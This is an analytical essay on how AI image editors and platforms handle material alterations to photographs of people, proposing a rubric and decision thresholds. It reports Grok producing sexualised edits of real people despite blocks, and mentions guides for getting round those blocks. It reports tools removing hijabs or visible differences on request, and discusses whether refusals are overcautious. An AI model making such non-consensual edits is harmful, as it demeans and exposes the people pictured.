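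This is a material alteration on any reading. A viewer would believe that Levy Armstrong had broken down during her arrest when she hadn't, even though the edit changed no object and removed nobody. It also demeaned her. A White House spokesman responded to criticism by writing that "the memes will continue", which amounts to a claim that nobody should have taken the picture as a record. That claim is less persuasive because the tears were realistic rather than absurd, and the picture came from an official government account.

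The NPPA objected that such changes give a false impression and weaken trust in visual media, especially when they come through official channels. PetaPixel also quotes the NPPA's complaint that the same government dismisses truthful images as "fake news". The association could do little more than object, because no press code binds a government that publishes directly to its followers. A news agency, by contrast, can dismiss its own photographer or refuse a palace's picture.

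### The "sharpened" campaign photograph

Olivia Reingold, a reporter for The Free Press, attended Abdul El-Sayed's election night event in Michigan on 3 November 2026, when he won a seat in the US Senate. She posted a photograph of a woman's shoes and bag, with a caption listing the designer items she had seen there. The post implied that El-Sayed's supporters were rich. Several outlets noticed odd details, and *Vanity Fair* pointed out that the bag and shoes had features the real designs lack.

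Reingold then confirmed that she had used ChatGPT to "brighten and sharpen" the picture. The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* quotes her defence: "After processing, it still shows these same things". She wrote that the woman was real and was wearing Valentino shoes and carrying a Chanel bag, so "the observation holds".

That is a test of the edit's effect, and it has some merit. If Reingold identified the brands correctly at the event, her caption was true and nobody came away with a false belief about what the woman wore. Every organisation in the table would have accepted brightening alone, within limits.

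The A.V. Club objects that sharpening with a generative model adds made-up details to the picture, and that these are departures from reality by default. This is the stronger argument here, because readers identify a designer bag by its clasp, stitching and proportions. Once the model had redrawn those, the picture was no longer evidence for the caption, and readers had only Reingold's word. A sceptical reader who compared the bag with Chanel's catalogue might have wrongly concluded that the woman was carrying a counterfeit.

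Her defence also depends on what she was reporting. If someone had later wanted to know the model of the bag, or whether the woman wore a wedding ring, the edited picture might have misled them. AP's rule avoids this problem because it protects details that nobody has yet recognised as important.

### What carries over to a consumer tool

Newsrooms can be this strict because they know what their pictures are for. A consumer tool that followed AP's code would not remove red-eye from a birthday snapshot. The agencies' rules have some value outside the newsroom because the European Commission's guidelines use "standard editorial practice" as the standard for background edits to journalistic images. The codes are the best written record of that practice, but a tool generally can't distinguish journalistic images from others.

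An AI image tool doesn't have the original in the contest's sense either. An uploaded file may be a screenshot or a picture that another program has already altered, and people wouldn't use a photo app that required the three frames taken before and the three taken after. If someone had uploaded the Princess of Wales's photograph and asked for more contrast, the tool could have made only that change and still returned a picture that the agencies would have withdrawn.

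The tool can still compare the file it received with the one it is about to return, and in Reingold's case that was the comparison that mattered. She asked for sharpness, and the fault lay in changes to details that she apparently hadn't noticed. The contest's method would need adapting, because subtracting one image from the other would show differences everywhere if the tool had regenerated the whole picture. The software would have to look for changed features, such as a clasp or a mole, instead of changed pixels.

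World Press Photo's list of past offences includes changes to marks on the body, shadows, small objects and body size, which a photographer might not think of as changes of content. Developers of consumer tools have no reason to forbid users from editing out their own moles, but they could reasonably treat an unrequested change to anything on the list as an error.

Discipline is harder to replace outside a newsroom. The Reuters guide warns that materially altering a picture "will lead to dismissal", a threat that works on people who have a job to lose and know what they have done to the picture. A parent or an anonymous account holder has no editor to enforce such a rule, and someone whose tool redrew a handbag without being asked may not know that the picture was altered.

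## What AI editors and online platforms permit today

Outside newsrooms, the practical limits on photo edits come from toolmakers, which can refuse to make an edit, and online platforms, which can require disclosure or remove the image. Platforms rarely have the original for comparison, so toolmakers are better placed to stop bad edits, though they have mostly concentrated on sexual ones.

### What the editing companies have put in writing

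OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, last updated on 22 July 2025, has the strictest published rule. It forbids users to edit a picture of "any real individual without their explicit consent". Taken literally, that rules out even brightening a wedding photograph without the consent of everyone in it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* of October 2025 are looser and bar using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could "confuse authenticity", which brightening a wedding photograph clearly would not do.

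An edit violates OpenAI's looser clause only if it fails both a consent test and an effect test. OpenAI therefore has to rely on its separate ban on harassment to prohibit an edit that puts a pig's snout on a classmate's face.

The company's technical safeguards work differently. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, its safety report on a recent image model, describes four layers:

1. Safety instructions block some requests before the model starts on a picture.
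2. Classifiers, which are models trained to sort pictures into categories, screen the uploaded photograph.
3. A further check considers the photograph and the request together, to catch malicious edits.
4. A last check analyses the output.

The third layer matters most for edits, because the picture and the request can each look harmless alone. A portrait of a politician and a request to add handcuffs, for example, together produce a fake picture of an arrest. All four layers check for violations of OpenAI's policies, not whether a face came through unchanged, though the OpenAI card does describe the model as keeping more of a picture's details when users change its setting or style.

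Children get extra protection. When OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT in March 2025, it barred edits to uploaded realistic photographs of children but allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card, which covers the model before Images 2.5, mentions several sets of evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that the company also required users of its Sora video tool who uploaded photographs of people to attest that those people had consented. An attestation makes careless users consider consent, but it doesn't stop dishonest users from attesting falsely.

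Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 bans intimate images made without consent and impersonation meant to deceive. It has no general ban on changing how a friend looks. In November 2025, Google promoted an editing feature in Google Photos with a sample request to remove one person's sunglasses and make another smile. An AI platform also gave Mischa Anouk Smith a smile without being asked.

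*Remove blemishes from a photo*, updated by Adobe on 12 August 2026, describes a button in the company's photo-processing software, Camera Raw, that finds "blemishes, moles, freckles, and other marks" on one or several faces and cleans up the skin. Unless the user adjusts the result, the button removes both pimples and moles, although a pimple will be gone in a week and a mole is part of how people recognise someone. World Press Photo would disqualify a picture for the same edit.

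The phone makers' tools were limited mainly by their capabilities. Apple's Clean Up, as released in 2024, removed things from a picture but had no text box for requesting changes such as a different facial expression. Samsung's Generative Edit, from the same year, let users erase, move or resize people as well as objects. Resizing a person is a bigger change than most retouching.

Meta's most contentious issue has been whose likeness its AI may use. Smith mentions a July 2026 backlash over who can generate images of other people, which came after a Meta AI update.

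### How Grok came to undress people

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, an Elon Musk company now owned by SpaceX. It has an account on X, Musk's social network. In late 2025, X users could ask that account to alter a photograph of a real person, and it would make the picture and post it publicly in a single step.

Many users asked Grok for pictures of people in less clothing. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Computer Weekly reports that 53 per cent of the pictures showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 per cent of those were of people presenting as women. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at at least 23,000. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample over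 eleven days. It is better read as an estimate of sexualised pictures of children than as a count of illegal ones.

xAI's acceptable use policy had already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. So the failure was only partly one of wording. The wording did leave much the same gap for bikini pictures as American and EU law on intimate images. The larger problem was that xAI did little to enforce even the rule it had. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

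The EU's Digital Services Act also required X, as a very large platform, to assess its services every year for risks of this kind. According to Vergnolle, X did not assess Grok in any of its three reports, and in one it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

Governments responded within days. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and announced a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and California opened an inquiry. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

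X announced its changes on 14 January. DW quotes the company's statement that it had taken "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for both paying and non-paying users. News reports disagreed about where this applied. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, described the block on edits as applying only in certain places. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X would block such edits through the Grok account everywhere, but would stop Grok from generating new pictures of real people in revealing clothing only where such pictures are illegal. This description matches X's statement better. TechSpot adds that X restricted all image creation and editing through the Grok account to paid subscribers, which makes users easier to trace but does not otherwise protect the people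 pictured.

### Whether the changes held

The blocks did not work well. On 15 January, their first day, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the edits were still possible. The blocks may only have been unfinished then, so the later evidence counts for more.

In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US congresswoman on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) points out that some of the material was stylised or wholly generated, so it didn't involve editing anyone's photograph. Part of the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it. InternetUA also reports that Canada's privacy commissioner made a preliminary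 finding that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building in safeguards from the start. The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

WIRED's dozens and the estimate of 23,000 count different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the problem had nearly vanished. Reporters came across the dozens on a website, while the 23,000 is an extrapolation of what the Grok account had posted on X. A large drop is plausible, since the January change closed the most public route. But X's promise covered the Grok account on X, and much of what WIRED found was somewhere else.

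The legal consequences have been slow:

- **UK.** Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open on 14 October, nine months after it began. Ofcom had by then set aside the questions about protecting children from pornography, to concentrate on whether X protects people from illegal content. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.
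- **EU.** The Commission's inquiry under the Digital Services Act was still unresolved on 3 December, the day after the separate ban on nudification tools reached existing products.
- **US states.** Virginia and Oregon sued in November, as Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, reports. New Mexico followed on 1 December with a suit that also names Musk personally and alleges that staff warnings went unheeded, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).
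- **Private plaintiffs.** Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, describes suits by people who allege that Grok made naked images from photographs of them as children.

xAI has also had a success. In October it got a Minnesota ban on nudification tools blocked before the ban could take effect, according to gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026), which guesses that the challenge rests on free speech. And SpaceX told prospective investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, including some about Grok.

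Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it hadn't enforced its existing rules. The British case partly answers that doubt. In February, Ofcom explained how little the UK's Online Safety Act covers AI chatbots. The Act covers X because users share content with each other there, but it applies much less to a separate app that makes a picture for one person. The EU's ban applies to the tool itself, so it can cover cases that a platform law misses. But a second law won't deter anyone if the regulator takes a year over its clearest case under the first. In September, Ofcom warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

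### A headscarf and a dress

By autumn 2026, the main assistants had a fairly firm rule against exposing bodies, but it did not stop them from removing religious clothing. In a Guardian test published on 1 October, ChatGPT and Grok both removed a woman's hijab from a picture when asked, while Gemini did so only after a request to make her look more western (Young, 2026, *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*). SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) adds that ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit, and that Gemini eventually did the same.

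The Guardian then asked for the woman's dress to be removed, and ChatGPT and Grok refused. ChatGPT explained that a hijab is a head covering, whereas removing a dress would expose the body. Grok offered a milder edit instead, such as changing the dress to underwear. That is close to what X had promised in January to stop, although the promise was about real people and the woman in the test was AI-generated.

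Using a generated woman was a decent choice because it harmed no real person, but the test therefore can't show how the tools treat a photograph of someone identifiable. It does show that they treat bare skin as the dividing line. For a woman who covers her hair in public, a realistic picture of her without a hijab is a material alteration under any sensible reading, and it may get her into real trouble at home or at work. ChatGPT acknowledged that the edit could be a meaningful violation of her privacy or religious practice, but only after making it.

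### The BBC's test with visible differences

Later that month, cases such as Rhiannon Morgan's newsletter photograph prompted BBC Wales to try a different kind of request. *Katie Piper calls out Grok AI* (Wetherill, 2026) describes another case, from July, in which people asked Grok to make Piper "look normal". Piper is a British television presenter who had hundreds of operations after an acid attack in 2008.

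According to Tech Times UK, the BBC gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences and asked them to make each person "normal". With the first photograph, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the visible difference and left clothing and hair unchanged. Claude and Meta AI refused and mentioned the importance of identity and representation. With a second photograph, Gemini also refused, while ChatGPT and Grok again complied.

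The test shows that ChatGPT and Grok will, at least sometimes, make this edit to a stranger's face on request, but it is too small to show how often. The refusals are weaker evidence, because a tool that complied three times out of four would still refuse two requests in a row about once in sixteen tries. Gemini's answer may have changed because of something in the second photograph, or by chance, since these models don't always respond the same way to the same request. Repeating each request twenty times would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

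Claude's refusal counts for less because, according to SmarterArticles, Claude doesn't generate or edit images and couldn't have made the edit anyway. Meta AI was therefore the only tool in the test that consistently declined and could presumably have made the edit.

The wording of the request also matters. "Normal" implies a judgement about the person, and a model may respond to the word rather than to the edit. The BBC's result doesn't show how Meta AI would handle a plain request to fade a scar on someone's chin, which is closer to what most people would type.

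### Should a tool refuse to change a face?

The first argument for refusing is that the edit affects the person in the picture, who often isn't the one asking for it. The presenter Nikki Lilly, who has a visible facial difference, writes in Marie Claire UK's *I Had To Grieve My Old Appearance* that someone who uses AI to alter another person's appearance is "erasing part of their identity". Morgan made a similar complaint about her own picture, saying that in seconds AI had wiped out the hospital appointments and bullying she had been through. A human retoucher can tell a stranger that such a request is distasteful, but a tool that complies will do it for anyone, thousands of times a day, and each result presents the visible difference as a fault to correct.

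One argument against refusing is that a woman with a birthmark may sometimes want a picture without it, for a dating profile or just to see. Changing Faces, the British charity that campaigns for people with visible differences, also runs a service that teaches people to cover scars and skin conditions with camouflage cream. Nobody accuses it of erasing its clients, because they choose to cover their skin. A tool that offers everybody else one-click freckle removal but refuses to remove her birthmark singles her out in the name of protecting her dignity. The refusal also implies that her face is a sensitive subject.

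Both arguments are about who decides, and they conflict only because the tool can't verify who is typing. The BBC's requests referred to "this person", with no sign that the person had asked for the edit, so refusing was reasonable. A request about "my chin" is different because the user is claiming the face as their own. No wording can stop someone from lying about that, but the lie is no easier than the false attestation of consent that OpenAI already accepted for videos. A flat refusal burdens only honest users, since a determined bully can use ordinary retouching software.

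The harm a false claim does also depends on whether the picture is shared. Removing a scar from a picture that stays on one phone does little harm, but posting the same picture under Piper's name is an insult, and the platform has to deal with it.

### What platforms ask people to disclose

Platforms wrote most of their disclosure rules with faked speeches and invented events in mind. The table lists the rules the companies published in 2023 and 2024, and the details may have changed since.

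| Platform | What the uploader must disclose | What is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube (March 2024) | Realistic video in which a real person seems to say or do something they didn't, or which alters a real event or place or invents a scene | Beauty filters, colour and lighting changes, background blur, anything clearly unrealistic |
| TikTok (2024) | Realistic images, video or audio that AI generated or significantly edited | Edits short of a significant change |
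| Meta (2024) | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that someone created or altered digitally | Still images |
| X (2023) | Nothing in general; X may label or remove deceptively altered media that is likely to cause confusion or harm | Memes and satire that don't cause significant confusion |

Platforms require little disclosure from people who post AI-edited still photographs. YouTube's rule applies to videos. Meta exempts pictures from its disclosure rule and relies on detecting markers in the file. When the White House posted its altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears, X's policy allowed the company to label it but didn't require the poster to disclose the edit. Only TikTok's rule clearly covers an AI-edited photograph of a person, and the photograph must be "significantly" edited.

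YouTube exempts beauty filters from disclosure without limiting how much they can change a person's appearance, and the European Commission set no limit for "cosmetic adjustments" either. A filter that evens out the light on a face qualifies, and so does one that narrows the jaw and lightens the skin. A video that makes someone look thirty pounds thinner might also need no disclosure, since the person isn't saying or doing anything new. This hardly matters in a cooking video, but if the same person is selling a diet plan, the altered body is false evidence that the plan works, and YouTube's rule as written doesn't clearly require disclosure.

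As well as requiring disclosure, TikTok's 2024 guidelines banned AI-made likenesses of anyone under 18, and of adults who weren't public figures and hadn't given permission. Labelling a likeness as AI-made did not exempt it from the ban. Public figures got less protection, on the usual ground that people must be free to mock and criticise them.

### Which changes have a rule at all

Sexual content is the only subject on which nearly all of these companies have a firm rule and some way to enforce it, and Grok showed what happens without that enforcement. Rules about identity mostly require consent, which OpenAI's policy demands but the company can rarely verify. The platforms' rules, like Google's ban on impersonation, mainly target deception, but the platforms look for it in what a person appears to say or do rather than in how the person looks.

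AI editors and platforms mainly treat ordinary changes of appearance as features or exemptions. Adobe has a blemish button, Google includes a smile among its sample edits, and YouTube exempts beauty filters. Meta AI's refusals in the BBC test come closest to a restriction, but about two refusals are weak evidence of a policy. The lack of restrictions is defensible for skin smoothing, which most people want and few object to. It is much less defensible for edits involving a hijab or a burn scar, where the tools' answers changed with the photograph or the phrasing.

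All of these rules also concern what a user requests or uploads. They would not have helped Smith, whose partner broke no policy by asking for a dalmatian. The closest thing to a commitment about unrequested changes is Canva's statement, after Morgan complained, that it "does not automatically retouch photos".

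## Writing a rule an editor can apply

To catch changes that nobody requested, a rule for an editor has to apply to the picture that comes out. One workable procedure has six steps:

1. The tool makes the edit but holds the result back.
2. It compares the result with the original and lists every difference, requested or not.
3. It sorts each difference by what changed: technical quality, a passing feature such as a pimple, a lasting feature such as a scar or skin tone, or something larger, such as an expression or who was present.
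4. It works out what the picture is for, as far as it can.
5. It looks up the response for that change in that use. If several differences call for different responses, the strictest applies.
6. It reverses any unrequested change to a lasting feature, or to anything larger, before it returns the picture.

Listing the differences is the content test. Sorting them is a way to approximate the effect test without knowing what each viewer will think.

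### What published taxonomies sort by

Researchers have published many ways of sorting edits, mostly to train or test software. *EditSleuth* (2026), a dataset for software that detects edits, sorts them into 12 categories by what the editor did. Its category for people includes both changing someone's expression and turning them into a Lego figure. *Unlocking the Potential of Image Editing via Concept Scaling and Dense Supervision* (2026) groups acne removal, cheekbone reduction and skin whitening together as portrait edits in its list of editing skills. Such lists help developers test what an editor can do, but they don't help decide which edits it should make.

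In *Beyond Real or Fake*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate retouching, tampering and full synthesis. They define retouching as restyling things a camera controls, such as background blur and colour temperature, while keeping the scene. Tampering is a local change to the content, so painting out a pimple would probably count. They accept that whether an edit is acceptable depends on the claim, the context and the policy that applies.

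Photography Icon's *Photo Retouching Ethics*, a guide for photographers, offers the most practical distinction. It sorts edits into five levels: basic correction, enhancement, cleanup, content alteration and fabrication. Under the guide, significantly altering someone's appearance is content alteration, but removing a temporary blemish such as a pimple is cleanup because the blemish isn't part of the person's true appearance.

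*T-IMPACT* (Singh, Yadav and Singh, 2026) rates how far an edit changes the story that a news picture and its caption tell. For example, adding glasses to a construction worker is low severity, changing the worker's face is medium, and removing the worker is high. The automatic score gives 35 per cent of the weight to the kind of object changed, 25 per cent to how out of place the result is, 20 per cent to contradiction, 15 per cent to how much the object stands out, and 5 per cent to how hard the edit is to see. The researchers chose these weights by judgement, and the scores match human ratings only weakly. The ranking also suits an anonymous worker better than a named person, since giving a politician someone else's face is at least as serious as removing her.

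The closest thing to a usable rubric is in Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Edit*. They sort edits into seven purposes, such as aesthetic enhancement, privacy protection and identity manipulation, and separately rate the harm if people believed the picture was real:

- **0:** nobody is misled about anything that matters, as when one dessert replaces another.
- **1:** a mild misrepresentation that someone might rely on.
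- **2:** the picture could mislead people about a person, product, place or event, for instance because a warning sign is gone.
- **3:** it could cause real harm, as fabricated evidence of an accident would.

Purpose and severity are independent, so an edit made purely for looks can still score 2. The human reviewers who checked the ratings couldn't give a high score just because they could imagine a harmful scenario, and they had the option of answering that the picture didn't allow a judgement.

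Nguyen and colleagues used two AI models to produce most of the ratings and withheld the typed instructions from both. The instructions in their source data were all polite, and including them had pushed every rating towards harmless. This is a good reason for an editor to classify the change itself rather than the request, since "please tidy up the background" can mean removing a witness.

Their rubric has no criterion for how the picture will be used, though. An editor removed a speedboat from a picture of a lake, and the models gave the result a 2. That seems too high for a postcard, but about right if an insurer wanted to know whether the boat was there.

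### A table for choosing the response

The table below pairs what changed in a picture with its purpose. Each cell gives one of the five responses available to a tool, followed by the main reason for it.

| Use | Technical quality | Passing features | Lasting features | Identity, expression, actions or who was present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private keepsake | Edit silently: nothing about the people changes | Edit silently: the pimple would have healed anyway | Edit and mark: the owner may choose, but pictures travel | Edit and mark: the family may later treat it as a record |
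| Portrait | Edit silently: viewers expect good light | Edit silently: viewers expect this too | Ask: the sitter should decide about a scar | Edit and label: strangers may know the person only from this picture |
| Advertisement | Edit silently: viewers expect polish | Edit and mark: clear skin may be part of the sales claim | Edit and label: viewers compare themselves with the body shown | Ask: people shown or cut out may not have agreed |
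| Identity document | Refuse: passport offices reject software changes | Refuse: the same rule applies | Refuse: a scar helps an officer match the face | Refuse: the document could identify the wrong person |
| News or evidence | Edit and mark: others need to be able to check the adjustment | Refuse: a red mark may be an injury | Refuse: the feature may identify someone | Refuse: the picture would report something that didn't happen |

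The two cells marked "ask" need a next step. If the sitter wants the scar gone from a portrait, the tool makes the edit and marks the file. If everyone affected by a change to an advertisement has agreed to it, the tool makes the edit and labels the picture; otherwise it refuses.

Some edits are unacceptable whichever row of the table they fall under, such as exposing someone's body without consent or putting a pig's snout on a classmate. A tool should check for those before it consults the table. The law can also require more than the table does. The main case where the table is too strict is blurring a face in a news picture to protect someone, which doesn't mislead readers because they can see the blur.

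The keepsake row is deliberately lenient. There is some evidence that people already treat edits to faces differently from other edits. In *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), people who edited personal photographs with AI rated how real each result felt from 1 to 5. Changes to the surroundings averaged 4.2 and changes to faces 2.8. Someone who has just edited a face may know that it isn't quite real, but their grandchildren won't, so the table requires a mark even for keepsakes.

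### Nine requests for one photograph

A hypothetical photograph shows a councillor at a protest against a library closure. She is a Black woman in her fifties with a scar on her chin and, that day, a pimple on her forehead. A man stands beside her, and behind them is a placard too blurred to read. The councillor wants the picture for her own album, the council's web team wants it as her official portrait, and a local newspaper wants it for its report on the protest.

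| Request | What changes | Album | Official portrait | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten the picture | Technical quality | Edit silently | Edit silently | Edit and mark |
| Remove sensor dust | Technical quality | Edit silently | Edit silently | Edit and mark |
| Remove the pimple | Passing feature | Edit silently | Edit silently | Refuse |
| Remove the scar | Lasting feature | Edit and mark | Ask | Refuse |
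| Slim her waist | Lasting feature | Edit and mark | Ask | Refuse |
| Lighten her skin | Lasting feature | Edit and mark | Ask | Refuse |
| Add tears | Expression | Edit and mark | Edit and label | Refuse |
| Remove the man beside her | Who was present | Edit and mark | Edit and label | Refuse |
| Sharpen the placard | What the protest was about | Edit and mark | Edit and label | Refuse |

Requests to adjust brightness or remove dust are the easiest, but even these depend on the setting. Enough brightening makes an evening protest look like an afternoon one. A dark speck against the sky may be dust or a stone in mid-air. A photographer can check the neighbouring frames, since dust on a sensor stays in the same position from one frame to the next, but a tool with a single file can't.

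Removing a pimple from a photo in the album is trivial. For a newspaper photo of a protest, one rule-writer might allow it because no reader cares about the pimple. Another would refuse because the tool can't distinguish a pimple from the mark of a thrown bottle, and readers want to know whether anyone was hurt.

**The scar** is the request reasonable people disagree about most. It is the councillor's face, and a rule that requires asking her about her own chin can feel insulting. But the request comes from the web team, and residents may expect to recognise her when they meet her. Asking "does she want this?" takes a few seconds and will sometimes reveal that nobody has asked her.

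An edit at **the waist** can be described as a clothing fix and still materially change how a person looks. Ohio State University's *Photo editing with AI*, a guide for its staff, accepts "changing clothing color and adjusting fit issues". Taking in a loose jacket fixes the fit, but it can also make the woman wearing it look thinner. A rule could allow changes to the cloth as long as the outline of her body stays the same. An editor can easily apply that rule where her shape is visible, but it means almost nothing if a winter coat hides it.

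**Lightening the skin** is different from brightening the picture, and a tool can measure the difference. Raising the exposure lightens the councillor's white collar and the wall behind her along with her face. If only her face gets lighter, the edit has changed her skin. Ohio State University accepts slight adjustments to skin but not a change of race or ethnicity, which leaves many edits between the two unaddressed. Some rule-writers would refuse the request in every use because skin lightening has long been associated with racism. The table lets the councillor decide about her own portrait, but the tool should never lighten her skin unasked. In the tests by Seo and colleagues, AI raters saw an unrequested change of apparent race in 14 per cent of edited portraits of Indian people and 1 per cent of those of White people.

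**The added tears** resemble a real case, the White House's altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* quotes her lawyer's objection that a fictitious picture could prejudice potential jurors. Hardly anyone would defend adding tears to a photo in the newspaper. Adding them to a photo in the album is more debatable, because although it is hard to think of a good reason for the edit, a private joke between friends doesn't need one.

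The man beside her could be a stranger, her husband or the developer who wants the library's land. Painting him out of the portrait is different from cropping him out, which the web team could do without a label. Viewers know that people may be standing beyond the edges of a photograph, but a picture with him painted out shows an empty space where he stood.

### The unreadable placard

If the camera didn't record the letters on the placard, a generative model that sharpens the photo generates new ones, even though sharpening sounds like a change to technical quality. The edited placard might read "SAVE OUR LIBRARY" or "SACK THE MAYOR", and the councillor would appear to be standing in front of that message.

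*GLYPH-SR* (2025) describes the two usual failures of software that enlarges pictures of text. Some methods produce letters that are sharp but wrong, and others avoid errors by leaving the text blurry. For the newspaper, blurry text is clearly better than wrong letters.

*TGSR* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses between the two for each piece of text. While the model sharpens a picture step by step, a detector flags text that is likely to come out wrong. The software steers those areas towards a plainer enlargement from a non-generative program and sharpens everything else as usual. To train the detector, Hu and colleagues blurred pictures whose text they knew, restored them with four enlargement models, and used a text-reading model to find the errors among more than 3.2 million pieces of text. In their tests, the method raised the share of recognised text that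 was correct by up to 17.7 percentage points.

A tool could apply the same idea to the councillor's picture by sharpening her coat and leaving the placard blurred. That would be better than any of the responses in the table, because the user would get most of what they wanted. But it wouldn't make generative sharpening safe for news, since models also invent details other than text. In the AI-enhanced still of the Minneapolis shooting, a kneeling agent was missing his head and hands, and a boot had become something like a jagged rock (Full Fact, *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online*, 2026). The picture reached the floor of the US Senate (Goldhamer and Chopra, *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate*, 2026).

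### When the tool doesn't know the use

The table is hard to apply because the tool usually can't detect which row is relevant. The council's web team and the newspaper could upload the same file with the same instructions. Asking every user what the picture is for would be tiresome, and users planning to misuse it would lie.

A tool can still make a reasonable guess about what a picture is for. Placards, uniforms and microphones suggest news. A face looking straight ahead against a plain background, with a request for 35 by 45 millimetres, suggests a passport photo. Without any such sign, the portrait row is a sensible default, because people often post pictures they first edited for themselves.

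The guess will sometimes be wrong, so the rule needs a threshold for acting under doubt. Let p be the probability that an edit is a material alteration. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning that the tool treats a material alteration as retouching, and F the cost of a false alarm, meaning that it treats retouching as material. If the tool treats the edit as retouching, the expected cost is pM. If it treats the edit as material, the expected cost is (1 − p)F. Treating it as material is cheaper when

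pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F/(F + M).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the tool should treat an edit as material when the chance that it is material exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent, even if the edit is probably harmless. For example, if 100 edits each have a 20 per cent chance of being material and a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, treating them all as retouching leads to 20 misses, or 180 units. Treating them all as material leads to 80 false alarms, or 80 units. At a 5 per cent chance, treating them all as retouching is better, with 45 units of harm compared with 95.

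The tool doesn't know how the picture will be used, so p, the probability that the edit is material, has to cover both public and private uses. Suppose the councillor's picture had no placards, the tool put the chance of a public use at 10 per cent, and removing the man would be material in 80 per cent of public uses and 2 per cent of private ones. Then p is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 0.098, just under the threshold. The placards might raise the chance of a public use to 50 per cent and p to 0.41, so the tool would treat the same request as material.

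The formula doesn't determine how bad each kind of error is. That depends on the tool's response as well as the use, since a needless mark in a file bothers almost nobody, while a needless refusal stops someone from editing their own holiday picture. At a threshold of 0.1, about nine in ten of the edits just above the line are harmless. Users can tolerate having those edits marked but would be infuriated to have them refused, so a tool that refuses should have a higher threshold than one that marks, unless a miss would be very harmful.

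Asking the user also imposes a burden, C. If an honest answer would settle the matter, asking is the best choice whenever C is smaller than both pM and (1 − p)F. With F at 1, M at 9 and C at 0.5, this holds for any p between about 0.06 and 0.5. Below that range the question isn't worth the interruption, and above it the tool can assume the edit is material. The range shrinks if users often lie.

All of this assumes that the tool's probabilities are accurate. If it assigns a 5 per cent chance of being material to edits that turn out to be material a quarter of the time, the formula will underestimate the risk and miss some of them.

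### Small edits add up

Suppose the web team asks five times in a row for the councillor's waist to be three per cent slimmer. A rule that permits changes of up to five per cent would allow every request if the tool compared each version only with the previous one, and her waist would end up at 0.97⁵, or 86 per cent, of its real width. If the tool compared each version with the original, the second request would exceed the limit, because the total change would be about six per cent.

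Editors also drift without any such plan. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026) repeatedly told several models to leave a picture unchanged, and the picture still changed a little each time. They think this happens because developers train editors on clean photographs, but in a long session an editor works from its own slightly faulty output.

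*MTEdit* (2026) compared image-editing methods over 5,000 editing sequences. Three commercial models began with image-quality scores similar to those of a method designed to avoid drift, but over eight edits their scores fell to between 3.5 and 3.8, while that method stayed at about 4.3.

AI editors can also alter a person's face in ways the user didn't request. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, gave six editors photographs of celebrities and four instructions in a row, about hair, hats, glasses and the direction of the head. They then used a face-recognition model to score how closely the face in each result matched other photographs of the same celebrity. For most of the editors, the average score across the four edited versions was 22 to 32 per cent lower than the score for the unedited picture. Part of that drop comes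 from the requested turn of the head, which also lowers the score. Nair and colleagues also counted about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, such as a new hair colour when the instruction mentioned only the cut. Every editor made more of these changes to photographs of men than of women.

Checking only what the latest edit changed can make the drift look like an improvement. *Agent Banana* (2026) reports that several editors' scores for preserving the background rose over successive edits while the pictures moved further from the original. This is probably because each editor had already redrawn the background in its own style, so redrawing it again changed little.

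The system in *Making Implicit Preservation Intent Explicit in Conversational Image Editing* (2026) already keeps the images from earlier in the session, including the original, and uses one as the source when a user wants something restored. For other requests, it gives the editor only the current version. A tool that stores the original could also use it for the comparison in step 2 of the procedure.

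No tool can do this if someone saves an edited picture and uploads it again in a new session. Only a record attached to the file could reveal the earlier changes.

### When someone else is asking, or the request is vague

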